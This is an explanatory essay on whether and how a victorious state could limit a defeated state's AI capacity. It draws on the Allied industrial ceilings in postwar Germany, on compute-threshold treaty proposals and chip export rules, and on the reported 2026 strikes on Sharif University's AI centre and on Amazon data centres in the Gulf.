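# Limiting a defeated state's capacity to develop advanced AI

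## What it would mean to limit a defeated state's AI capacity

The victors in a war sometimes limit the loser's military capacity after the fighting ends, a practice called post-war armament control. In 1919 the Allies capped Germany's army at 100,000 men and forbade it tanks, submarines and an air force. In 1991 the United Nations Security Council imposed limits on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its ballistic missiles. Artificial intelligence (AI) now matters enough to armies and economies that a future victor might want to limit it too. Could a victor keep a defeated state from building advanced AI, by what means, and for how long?

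No known peace settlement has tried to limit a defeated state's AI capacity, so all the evidence is indirect. Some is historical, mainly from the limits on Germany, Japan and Iraq, which concerned factories and weapons. Some comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, in which data centres came under attack and a strike hit Sharif University in Tehran. The rest is technical work on controlling AI chips, which includes measurements and models as well as proposals that nobody has tried on an unwilling state.

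### The things a victor could limit

Most current AI is software that learns to perform tasks from data, whereas older software followed rules a programmer wrote. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI (data, algorithms and computing power) and the people who combine them. A victor drafting clauses to limit a defeated state's AI capacity would want a list of more physical things.

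Limits on a defeated state's AI capacity would start with chips. Advanced AI runs on specialised processors, many of them descended from the graphics chips that researchers began using to train AI systems around 2010 to 2012. The computing power these chips supply for training or running AI is called compute. To train a large model, a developer connects thousands of chips in a data centre, which uses a great deal of electricity. Few states have factories that can make these chips, and a handful of companies dominate chip design, manufacturing and the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. Almost any state that might plausibly lose a war would therefore be importing its chips.

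The other inputs are harder to seize. Researchers carry methods in their heads, and methods matter a lot. Earlier researchers already had about as much data and compute as the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, needed, but they lacked the design. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much AI capability a given amount of compute yields. A finished model consists of weights, the numbers set during training. Weights are stored as a file that anyone with access can copy, so a state that lost every data centre it owned could still keep its best model on a few drives.

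This is why so many proposals for controlling AI focus on chips. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons: outsiders can detect large clusters, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, the hardware can be counted, and only a few firms make it. They wrote for policymakers rather than occupying armies, but all four reasons would also apply to a victor. They also warn that progress in algorithms and hardware erodes a fixed limit, that evaders adapt, and that some dangerous systems need little compute. That last problem could be worse with a defeated state than with a technology company, because a program that steers a drone to its target may need far less compute than any limit officials would set with large language models in mind.

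Chips are also used both to train AI models and to run them. In training, a developer passes huge amounts of data through a model and adjusts its weights, which takes more computing power than any other part of development. Running the model means using it for tasks such as answering a question or writing code. Each use takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed for training, but running a million copies at once still requires a great many chips. A ban on large training runs would therefore leave the defeated state free to run a model trained by someone else. A cap on its total number of chips would limit both activities, but would have little effect if the state needed only a few copies.

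Two units recur in any discussion of such caps. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers do on numbers with a decimal point, and the number of FLOP in a training run says how much work went into it. (With "per second" attached, the same letters describe a chip's speed.) An H100-equivalent measures hardware: it is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, so a chip half as fast counts as half. An H100 manages at best about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training. The two units connect like this:

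training compute = H100-equivalents × 10^15 FLOP per second × seconds × share of peak speed achieved

A compute ceiling is a fixed maximum on a state's AI chips, data-centre power or training-run size. A ceiling on chips slows a state down. Ten thousand H100s working for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak give roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and one thousand would take 900 days to complete the same run. A ceiling on FLOP per run instead prohibits training runs above a set size, so someone has to detect violations. H100-equivalents are a crude measure of a chip stockpile because they leave out memory and the speed of the links between chips. Two stockpiles with the same total can therefore differ a good deal in what they can train.

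### When victors reach for armament control

In the introduction to *From Versailles to Baghdad*, a United Nations volume he edited, Fred Tanner (1992) describes post-war armament control as "unilateral, coercive and often punitive". The coercion distinguishes it from ordinary arms control, in which rivals bargain and hope to build some mutual confidence. Tanner thinks the coercion also keeps such regimes from becoming lasting agreements.

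Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for negotiated arms control. AI is dual-use, and its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical. Checking compliance would therefore mean prying into a state's military and economic secrets, which no great power will let a rival do. A defeated state, however, might be forced to allow it. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), see less of a problem, because they expect a project to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every mental task) to look quite unlike civilian AI. That may be true of a project on that scale, but a victor that wanted to limit smaller projects would still face the difficulty Vaynman and Volpe describe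 in telling military from civilian uses.

Victors imposed formal armament control after surprisingly few of the twentieth century's wars. Tanner argues that most wars leave no use for it. Often the victor has already destroyed or captured the loser's weapons in the fighting. Sometimes the war was too limited, as in the Falklands in 1982, when Britain won but had neither the power nor the motive to restrict Argentina's forces afterwards. And a victor that absorbs or occupies the whole country does not need a separate regime. Armament control becomes attractive when a war stops before the winner has broken the loser's war machine, because it can then replace further fighting. In November 1918 the German army was beaten, but it marched home in good order, and the industry of the Ruhr was undamaged and in German hands. The Allies would have suffered heavy losses if they had tried to occupy the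 country.

The comparison with AI is fairly direct, since a state could lose its air force and navy and sue for peace with its power stations, engineers and half its data centres intact. How much the victor could then do about them depends on how the war ended, which differs across the historical cases.

A full occupation would make it easy to limit a defeated state's AI hardware, since soldiers can enter the data centres. A separate regime becomes necessary when the occupier prepares to leave. The Allies occupied all of Germany after it surrendered in May 1945, and when Western governments let West Germany rearm from 1954, they attached controls that lasted until 1986. Japan signed its surrender on 2 September 1945 and remained under an American-led occupation until 1952. It emerged with no treaty limits on its arms, only those in its own constitution.

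Limits on AI would be needed most where a defeated state is left intact, because it keeps its researchers, its electricity grid and any chips or data centres that the inspecting power does not know about. Germany, for example, signed the Treaty of Versailles on 28 June 1919 with its government and industry still standing, and Allied inspectors worked there until 1927. A coalition led by the United States defeated Iraq in early 1991 without occupying the whole country, and on 3 April the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire.

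**Coercion without defeat.** The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and bombed it without occupying it. In early December the United States was still blockading its ports. President Trump declared a ceasefire reached in June over on 11 July, as Holland and Alashray (2026) reported in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*. Whether Iran has lost is disputed. Trump insists that the war is won, a claim Al-Sharif reports and argues against in *Trump's 'no war, no peace' strategy on Iran has run its course*. A European official quoted in Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) said the campaign had "achieved the opposite of what was intended". Defeated governments do not usually set terms, but in December Iran was calling its own seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz non-negotiable,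 according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

"Subjugated state" covers any state under occupation or lasting outside coercion, whether or not it formally surrendered. Iran qualifies only because of the coercion. Its attackers can destroy what they find and stop what arrives by sea, but they have nobody on the ground, and Iran refuses to let even nuclear inspectors back while the war lasts.

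### Why a victor might want the limits

The most ambitious reason is a belief that a lead in AI could settle wars outright. People who hold this belief speak of a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a leading AI power might reassure other governments, describes this as the ability to prevail in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

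Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the case most strongly in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists working day and night, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the resulting gap to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition dead and at least 20,000 Iraqi dead. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, and possibly only months, could give as great an advantage. He argues that even nuclear forces would be vulnerable, because better sensors would find the submarines and swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the launchers. He wants the leader to then use its position to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world, as the United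 States did with nuclear non-proliferation. This would limit other states' AI without waiting for a war.

His example is awkward for him, though. The coalition of 1991 had about as decisive an advantage as any army has enjoyed, yet its victory created the problem of armament control. The coalition left Saddam Hussein in power and had to rely on inspectors to find out what weapons he had.

Others hold views similar to Aschenbrenner's. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as hoping in 2024 that democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argues that AI models have already become tools of national strategic importance, citing one Anthropic model's cybersecurity abilities. Pimpale argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a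 large enough lead could let one nuclear power disarm another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a state with a decisive advantage could turn international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", and warns that a race could end with humans losing control of AI altogether. A government that took the risk of losing control seriously would have a reason to restrain a defeated state's AI projects even if it did not fear that state's army.

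Katzke and Futerman, who accept the strong claim only for the sake of argument, identify two conditions that must be met for it to hold. The jump in capability must be sudden, because rivals can match a gradual one or attack the project before it succeeds. The new AI must also be able to defeat nuclear deterrents.

James Fearon, a political scientist and the main sceptic in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, disputes the second condition. He argues that to cancel nuclear deterrence, AI would have to deliver either a strike that destroys all of an enemy's warheads or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would require finding every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and buried cache at about the same moment, through thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse, while the enemy is free to scatter decoys. The defence would have to stop more than missiles, because a desperate state could smuggle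 warheads in. His example is North Korea, which nobody dares invade even though it has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the American population.

Fearon seems more persuasive on reliability. Aschenbrenner describes devices that might work, and Fearon asks how any leader could know that they would all work the first time. But if nuclear weapons keep protecting the states that have them, most of the states that end up occupied or under inspection will be non-nuclear, and Fearon's argument doesn't apply to them. Against a non-nuclear state, a large lead in AI could be decisive in conventional war, as stealth aircraft and guided bombs were in 1991. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the same book, adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is correct, so a victor might impose limits out of a groundless fear.

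Others doubt the premise. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, says superintelligence "is not a given". Its most important figures for a defeated state are the shares of the world's AI cluster performance in May 2025, when the United States held about 75 per cent, China 15 and everyone else the remaining 10. The war with Iran offers a weak test of the more modest claim that a lead in AI decides wars by itself. Segal reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude model in their operations there, yet despite this and overwhelming superiority in nearly everything else, they were in a stalemate nine months later. That result does not support the claim, though the test involved only 2026 models and a war the United States chose to limit.

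A defeated middle power would have too small a share of the world's chips to beat its conqueror to superintelligence. Narrower worries are more believable. Fearon expects advanced AI to spread the ability to make biological and chemical weapons and to run campaigns of mass subversion, Amodei points to cyberattacks, and Aschenbrenner fears that a state such as North Korea or Iran will steal the weights of another country's model. Most of these dangers come from running a capable model, which takes far less hardware than training one, so limits meant to prevent them would be harder to enforce by counting chips than limits meant to prevent a race to superintelligence.

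## Setting limits on industry and computing power

The closest precedent for a compute ceiling is the cap that the Allies put on German industry after 1945. They limited steel above all because armies need it, but a peacetime economy needs it too. In March 1946 they allowed all of Germany 5.8 million tons of steel a year, and by April 1949 they allowed the western zones alone 11.1 million. The Allies raised the ceiling themselves, largely because they were paying for its effects.

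### Germany's industrial ceilings

The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union governed occupied Germany through the Allied Control Council. In March 1946 they adopted the Level of Industry plan. They wanted to remove Germany's capacity for war and take machinery as reparations, but leave enough industry for a peaceful economy. They expected production to settle at about 55 per cent of its 1938 level. The plan banned some products, including weapons, synthetic oil, primary aluminium and radio transmitters. It capped the output of others, including machine tools, which were limited to 11.4 per cent of the 1938 figure.

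Germany could keep steelworks able to produce 7.5 million tons a year, but could make no more than 5.8 million tons in any single year. The lower figure was the result of four months of bargaining. Time reported that the Soviet Union had started at 3 million tons and Britain at 12 million.

The Allies treated any plant above the ceilings as surplus, to be dismantled and either shipped away as reparations or destroyed. The first plan listed about 1,800 plants in western Germany for dismantling, according to *The Audit of Defeat*, a history of German industry after the war.

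The plan lasted 17 months. In August 1947 the United States and Britain, which had merged the economies of their two zones, issued a revision (*Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones*, 1947, in German History in Documents and Images). The drafters conceded that the old steel limit was "clearly insufficient" even for the shrunken economy of the original plan. They set a new limit of 10.7 million tons for their two zones alone and aimed to return industry there to roughly its 1936 level. They also raised the allowance of passenger cars from 40,000 a year to 160,000. The new dismantling list for the two zones, summarised in Papers Past's *War Reparations*, cut the number of plants from 1,636 to 682, of which 302 were war plants. The French listed another 176 plants in their zone.

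The drafters started with the need for food. The two zones had accounted for all of Germany's pre-war food deficit, and they now held at least six million more people than in 1936. Feeding them and supplying their factories would take about $2 billion of imports a year. To pay for those, the zones would have to export at least 15 per cent more than in 1936. But metals, machinery and chemicals had earned two-thirds of pre-war exports, and the 1946 plan had cut these industries hardest. If the increase had to come entirely from unrestricted industries such as textiles and ceramics, those industries would have to export about 90 per cent more, which the drafters called "obviously impracticable". The occupiers therefore could not keep a low ceiling on industry and also have Germany pay for its own food. By 1948 the United States and Britain had spent close to $1.5 billion on relief food, which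 they charged to the Germans and could not expect to recover soon.

Germany's neighbours also needed its coal and machinery for their own recovery, which the United States began to finance in 1948 through the Marshall Plan. As relations with the Soviet Union broke down, Washington also came to want a stronger western Germany. Historians often treat the Cold War as the main reason for the change. *The Audit of Defeat* grants that it may have been, but points out that occupation officials were already departing from the harsh policy before President Truman announced his strategy of containing the Soviet Union. General Lucius Clay, the American deputy military governor, stopped reparations deliveries to the French and Soviet zones on 4 May 1946, barely a month after the first shipments. He worried about both the German economy and the quarrel among the occupiers, so the two motives are hard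 to separate even at the start.

**Capacity above the ceiling.** In April 1949 the three western powers spared all or part of another 159 plants. According to Papers Past's *Sharp Reduction*, this left western Germany able to make about 13.5 million tons of steel a year, though its ceiling was 11.1 million. This gap worried the French. In January 1949 Wayne Jackson, an American State Department official, described their position in *Memorandum by Mr. Wayne G. Jackson*. France and the Benelux countries wanted a permanent limit on steel, and the United States did not. The French feared that Germany would use any capacity it kept above the ceiling, or at least keep pressing for a higher one, so they wanted the surplus steelworks removed. Jackson also saw a commercial motive, since German mills could probably undersell their competitors, but he doubted that it explained much of the popular support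 in western Europe for limits.

The occupiers kept dismantling plants while they raised the production ceilings, which made the programme look absurd. At Salzgitter, a steelworks built by the Nazi state, they let the first blast furnace restart in April 1949 while crews were still demolishing the rest, according to Salzgitter AG's *History of the Salzgitter plant*. Desperate workers occupied parts of the site in March 1950. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament in June 1949 that crews had worked on 204 plants in the British zone in the three months to the end of May and had finished 12 (Hansard, 1949). In *The British-German fight over dismantling* (2016), Tollefsen calls the programme the biggest crisis between the British and the Germans during the occupation. By 1949 the Germans believed that Britain was dismantling plants to get rid of competitors, and the US Congress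 was campaigning to stop it. The Petersberg Agreement of November 1949 took most of the remaining large steelworks off the dismantling list. Salzgitter stayed on it because Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, told his colleagues that giving way there would end his political career.

By 1950 the occupiers had removed equipment from 706 plants in western Germany and cut steel capacity by 6.7 million tons. The dismantling caused bitterness, but *The Audit of Defeat* puts the total loss at only about 4 per cent of West German industry's capital stock. Almost another 3 per cent was lost because owners who expected to lose their plants stopped repairing them. The historian Rainer Karlsch gives a similar figure for the west, 3 to 5 per cent, but finds that the Soviets dismantled about a third of industrial capacity in the east. An occupier can therefore remove much of a country's industry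 if it is willing to leave the country poor.

West German mills exceeded the steel limit of 11.1 million tons in 1950. The three western powers kept that limit when they revised the controls in April 1951, in a text the UK Foreign Office published as *Agreement Concerning Industrial Controls*. But they exempted any steel that would help "the defence effort", meaning their own defence. The Korean War had begun the year before, and they had begun to want German industry to support them.

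### Limits that engineers design around

A ceiling can also fail because it limits the wrong quantity. The Treaty of Versailles held new German armoured ships to 10,000 tons but, as Tanner points out, put no limit on the size of their guns. The Allies also left out a limit on Germany's military budget, which Marshal Foch, the Allied commander, had proposed in January 1919, so Germany could spend freely on naval research. It built ships known as pocket battleships, which carried six 28-centimetre guns and officially met the 10,000-ton limit, though Germany quietly exceeded it. Other navies had agreed in 1922 that their cruisers of that size would carry guns of no more than about 20 centimetres. British officials noticed what German designers were doing and did not try to stop it.

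Nvidia did something similar with US export rules, but openly and legally. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which did the arithmetic for AI as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips less than half as fast. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software to work around the slow links.

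A year later the United States dropped the test for link speed and tightened the one for processing power. The new rules used a score called total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the rules would have covered a chip of its type. Because the rules limited processing power, Nvidia's engineers put their effort into memory. The H20 was a poor chip for training, but its memory was faster than the H100's, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model.

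The western Allies had faced the same problem with electronic valves, the glass tubes that did the work of transistors, and their 1951 agreement is the closest historical precedent for a limit on chip performance. It set two thresholds, 50 watts of power and a frequency of 250 megacycles a second, and banned several types altogether, including valves for storing data and certain semiconductor devices. Unlike American export controls, it also required a licence for any valve that was on neither the permitted list nor the banned list, so an Allied official had to review a new design before its manufacturer could benefit from it. Confidential instructions to those officials closed a loophole by excluding from the permitted list any valve that kept more than half its normal efficiency above 250 megacycles.

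A victor could copy that arrangement for chips, but it would need a standing body of engineers with legal authority in the defeated state. The Allies had one only because they were still occupying Germany.

### What a compute ceiling could count

Besides the performance of each chip, a victor could limit the number of chips, the megawatts that data centres draw, or the FLOP in a single training run. Limits on chips and megawatts resemble the cap on Germany's steel capacity, because they restrict what the state is able to do. A limit on FLOP per run resembles the cap on its annual steel output, because it leaves the capacity in place and restricts how the state uses it.

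The most developed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), combines several of these. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would not need approval. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence could kill everyone. It deliberately chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, and it thinks setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. DeepSeek's R1, which was close to the best models of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, only four times the limit.

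*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains how to count the computation used in training. A chip can do more operations a second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. To stop developers evading the limits by changing precision, inspectors would count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The draft's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on narrower material. The draft also sets a lower cap, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of any model that existed before the treaty. That cap would matter a good deal if a defeated state had saved its best model on a few drives.

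If a victor fears new models, a limit on training FLOP restricts them directly. But it is the hardest limit to check, because nobody can see a training run from outside the building. A state could also divide its work into several specialised models, each under the limit. The limit becomes less restrictive as algorithms become more efficient. Scher and colleagues accept that a model trained at their threshold in a few years may be far more capable than one trained at it today, so they would also restrict research.

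For that reason both drafts also control chips. The *Tentative Draft* would require every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, to be kept at a declared site open to monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together, or are connected by fast enough links. States would have 120 days to find and move their clusters. The threshold fits the limits on training fairly well, since 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would need about 18 days to do 10^22 FLOP and about five years to do 10^24.

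The limit of 16 H100s is much less suited to preventing a state from running a model it already has. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of DeepSeek-R1 take up roughly 700. Two ordinary servers with 16 H100s in total could therefore run the model and still be exempt.

A great advantage of counting chips is that inspectors can return the next year and count them again. But they must first decide what to count. The *Tentative Draft* covers hardware not designed for AI if it could be used effectively for AI, which might include a warehouse of gaming computers. Any conversion rate between different chips also leaves something out, as the H20 shows.

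A limit on electricity use would remove the need to identify chips. Ten thousand H100s draw roughly 14 megawatts, including servers and cooling, which is enough to be noticeable on a power grid. But a fixed limit would allow more computing as chips become more efficient. Nvidia's B200, which followed the H100 by about two years, does more than twice as much work while drawing 1,000 watts instead of 700. A state that replaced its H100s with B200s could increase its compute by more than half within the same limit. A power cap would also apply equally to a data centre full of AI chips and one that handles bank payments.

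Both drafts assume that the parties have consented. Scher and colleagues imagine a coalition led by the United States and China. Each member wants proof that the others are complying and uses its own police and intelligence agencies to find chips at home. For states outside the coalition, they propose sanctions, export controls and, if necessary, disruption of the dangerous project. Under the *Tentative Draft*, a developer could go ahead with a mid-sized training run if the inspecting agency had not replied within 30 days. A victor would surely treat the lack of a reply as a refusal.

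The ceiling in these drafts binds every country, so none falls behind by complying. A ceiling imposed only on a defeated state would hold it back while other countries went on training larger models.

A victor could borrow the drafts' provision for urgent changes. The head of the inspecting agency could change a threshold at once if delay was dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the agency's council confirmed it. The United States took a year to revise its October 2022 chip rules, and a peace treaty would normally take longer to amend than an export rule.

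### Hospitals, firms and universities

How low would a ceiling on chips have to be? That depends on the breakout time the victor wants, meaning the time the state would need, once it broke the limits, to gain the forbidden capability. Suppose the victor forbids a run of 10^24 FLOP and wants a year's warning. With the same assumption of 40 per cent of peak speed, the calculation is:

chips allowed = 10^24 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds) ≈ 80

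Eighty H100s is a tiny allowance for a whole country. In 2024 Princeton University announced a cluster of 300 for its own researchers, which could finish the forbidden run in a little over three months. If the victor cared only about runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, the allowance would rise to about 8,000 chips. That might be enough for a medium-sized country's universities, but probably not for its industry as well. These figures are rough, and a real state would lose time to breakdowns and inexperience, but they show how much a strict ceiling would restrict civilian research and industry.

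Hospitals use AI chips to read scans, drug companies use them to search for new compounds, and firms increasingly need them to write software. A ceiling on compute limits all of these uses, just as the ceiling on German steel limited tractors as well as tanks. In 1947 the Allies estimated that their two zones needed 19,500 tractors a year but had the capacity for only 16,500. Steel shortages also held other German industries below the levels the occupiers had allowed.

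The usual answer is to make exceptions. The *Tentative Draft* would allow them for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, by a two-thirds vote of the agency's council. The Allies also made exceptions for valves, and told their officials to license a peaceful use unless they had reason to suspect a military one. This was workable because a factory that made valves for radios could not easily repurpose them once it had sold them. But a hospital that gets 300 chips for reading scans can immediately use them to train a language model instead.

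Supporters of compute controls often point out that governments already track uranium around the world, and that nobody considers this tyranny. Critics reply that uranium is a poor comparison. In large quantities it has essentially two uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can track the fuel to the reactor without monitoring what people do with the electricity. AI chips are themselves general-purpose, so to find out whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or serving a hospital, an inspector has to look at the work it is doing, and therefore at its customers. So far nobody has found a technical method that reliably identifies the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private. The critics add that whoever ran such a system would hold enormous power over everyone else and might not give it up.

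Supporters reasonably reply that training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so inspectors could watch large clusters and ignore the computers that most people own. They would not need to know what every customer was doing either. Scher and colleagues would start with a simpler check of whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one. Nuclear inspectors also monitor civilian industry, visiting power reactors because spent fuel contains plutonium.

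The reply seems good for very large training runs but weaker for smaller workloads. A state that trained a modest model to guide drones, or ran a stolen one, would use a cluster that looked much like a university's. In such cases the critics are right that an inspector would have to examine the computing work itself.

Privacy objections may carry little weight with a victor, since occupying armies have usually intruded further than reading computer logs. The economic cost would remain, and steel is a better precedent for it than uranium. The Allies could not track whether each ton of steel went into a tank or a tractor, so they limited the total and then had to feed a country that could not earn its living. A victor who capped compute tightly would face a similar economic burden. Hospitals and exporters would ask for more chips every year, and the victor's own companies might be eager to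 sell them.

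## Destroying chips and data centres

A victor that found a compute ceiling too costly to police could remove or destroy the hardware instead. If it had troops in the country, they could do this without bombing. A server holding eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so soldiers could take away ten thousand of the chips in fewer than ten lorries. This would take far less time than it took to dismantle steelworks in postwar Germany. The troops could also wreck the machines on site, as American troops did in November 1945 with Japan's cyclotrons, which were instruments for nuclear research.

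A victor with no troops on the ground has to attack chips and data centres from the air, and until 2026 there was little evidence of how well that works. Some came from the war with Iran, in which the United States and Israel bombed Iran's main AI facility and Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

### The strike on Sharif University

Sharif University of Technology in Tehran is Iran's leading engineering school. At about 2:30 a.m. on 6 April, a bomb hit its information technology centre, according to an interview with its president, Masoud Tajrishi, in Mehr News' *ناگفته‌هایی از تخریب مرکز فناوری اطلاعات دانشگاه شریف در جنگ رمضان*. (News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026) reports that Iran's Fars agency placed the strike on the previous evening.) Iran's first vice-president said the weapon was a bunker-buster. The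 blast also wrecked the university's transport institute, its water and environment centre and its philosophy of science group. Nobody died, because the university was teaching online.

The centre housed the hardware of Iran's national AI platform, which the government had unveiled in early 2025. The platform ran more than 20 language models, including the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek and the American model Llama, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *الهجمات تطاول أهم منصة للذكاء الاصطناعي في إيران*. Between 50 and 60 organisations used it directly, and perhaps one to two million people used it indirectly through apps. Demand had risen sharply because Iran's connection to the global internet kept failing and the platform could run on a domestic network.

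Iran's AI capacity was tiny by the standards of other countries. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed put it at about 10 petaflops, or 10^16 operations a second. If that figure refers to the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, it equals about ten H100s, and the draft treaty that would make states declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would not have covered it. Supercomputer centres often quote their speed in 64-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about 30 times more slowly. On that reading, Iran had the equivalent of about 300 H100s, the size of the cluster Princeton bought for its own researchers.

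A month after the strike, Tajrishi put the university's losses at about 10 trillion tomans. The figure given in June was about $53 million, which is probably another version of the same estimate. AI chips can account for only a small part of the losses. Even 300 H100s would have cost about $9 million at 2025 prices, though a country under sanctions pays more. Much of the rest was ordinary computing. About 1,500 companies used the data centre, and roughly 760 technology firms around the campus kept their own servers there. Satellite images compared in Al Jazeera's *ضربة في قلب جامعة شريف بطهران* (2026) show that the damage was still clearly visible on 12 June, more than two months after the strike.

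**Why the attackers chose it.** Israel said it would attack military infrastructure inside Iranian universities, which it claimed the army and the Revolutionary Guards were using, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). That was a claim about universities in general, and Tajrishi insisted that the centre was entirely civilian. The day after the strike, he told reporters that its computers had modelled air pollution and oil spills in the Gulf and had done the AI processing for Bale, an Iranian messaging app. He concluded that the enemy wanted to keep Iran from acquiring AI, according to Mehr News' *اعلام آمادگی ایرانیان خارج کشور برای بازسازی زیرساخت‌های دانشگاه شریف*. A month later he gave a different explanation, that the strike was a reprisal for Iran's attack on Oracle, the American software company.

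A student who worked at the centre also denied any military connection in an interview for *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks* (Hearst, 2026). That may be true, but a platform that runs general-purpose language models for the oil ministry could run them for the army just as easily. The wider pattern of bombing is more informative. Iran's science minister said that at least 30 universities had suffered damage, and the targets included a laser laboratory and a laboratory that developed satellites. This fits a campaign against Iranian technology better than a reprisal for one attack on Oracle. It also fits Israel's account, since lasers and satellites have military uses.

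### Rebuilding in Tehran

The bomb did not destroy the software of Iran's national AI platform because several backup copies existed, the official in charge said in Mehr News' *راه اندازی مجدد هسته نرم‌افزاری «سکوی ملی هوش مصنوعی»*. The models were also easy to replace, since anyone can download Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek again. Around June the government announced that the platform would restart within days on capacity from private companies, with a more resilient design, according to Tehran Times' *National AI platform to be redeveloped*.

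But in the autumn Tajrishi said that none of the hardware had been rebuilt, because the university had received no money for it. Sharif had supplied AI processing to about 170 universities and research centres, and that service had stopped completely. He denied that other centres had filled the gap. The university was renting a bare minimum of capacity for 10.5 billion tomans a month, about a thousandth of its estimated loss.

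Mehr News' *حمایت فوری برای بازسازی زیرساخت پردازشی AI؛ قطع ارائه خدمات به ۱۷۰مرکز* reported that Tajrishi disputed the valuation of the destroyed machines. The assessors had used the machines' book value after years of depreciation, but the university has to pay today's prices in foreign currency to replace them, and the rial has collapsed. Officials had also told him that the state could pay no more than about 5 trillion tomans. Four banks have now agreed to finance the repair of four damaged universities over up to 24 months, in return for tax credits.

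Tajrishi was lobbying for money when he said this, so he had reason to make the situation sound as bad as possible. But the government had good reason to publicise a recovery, and there has been little to publicise. Press TV's *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency* (2026) reports that Sharif opened an AI centre in late November to help industry save energy. The centre could be using rented computers, so its opening does not show whether the university has its own again.

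### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

In early March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and further damage from the water used to fight the fires. At the worst-hit building in Dubai, only 14 racks of one type of server were out of action and five more were affected, according to an internal Amazon document described in Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*. Damage to the building, the cooling and the power supply stopped everything else.

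At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several more months. By then Bahrain had lost a second group of data centres, which took the whole Bahrain region offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in mid-September, six months after the first strikes, Amazon concluded that it could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of its three zones in the Emirates. Any data that customers had stored only there was permanently lost. Amazon said it was replacing the equipment in the Emirates and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

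Amazon's customers recovered much faster than its data centres. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company based in Dubai, moved its services to another Amazon region overnight and announced a full recovery the next day. Most of the customers in Bahrain had moved before the region went down in April, according to Business Standard's *AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain, UAE cloud zone*. They could move because Amazon has data centres around the world and was willing to host them elsewhere. Sharif's users didn't have this option, since American sanctions bar them from most foreign services. A defeated state would probably be in Sharif's position unless the victor let it rent computing power abroad. In that case, the victor's own companies could see what it was doing and cut off its access.

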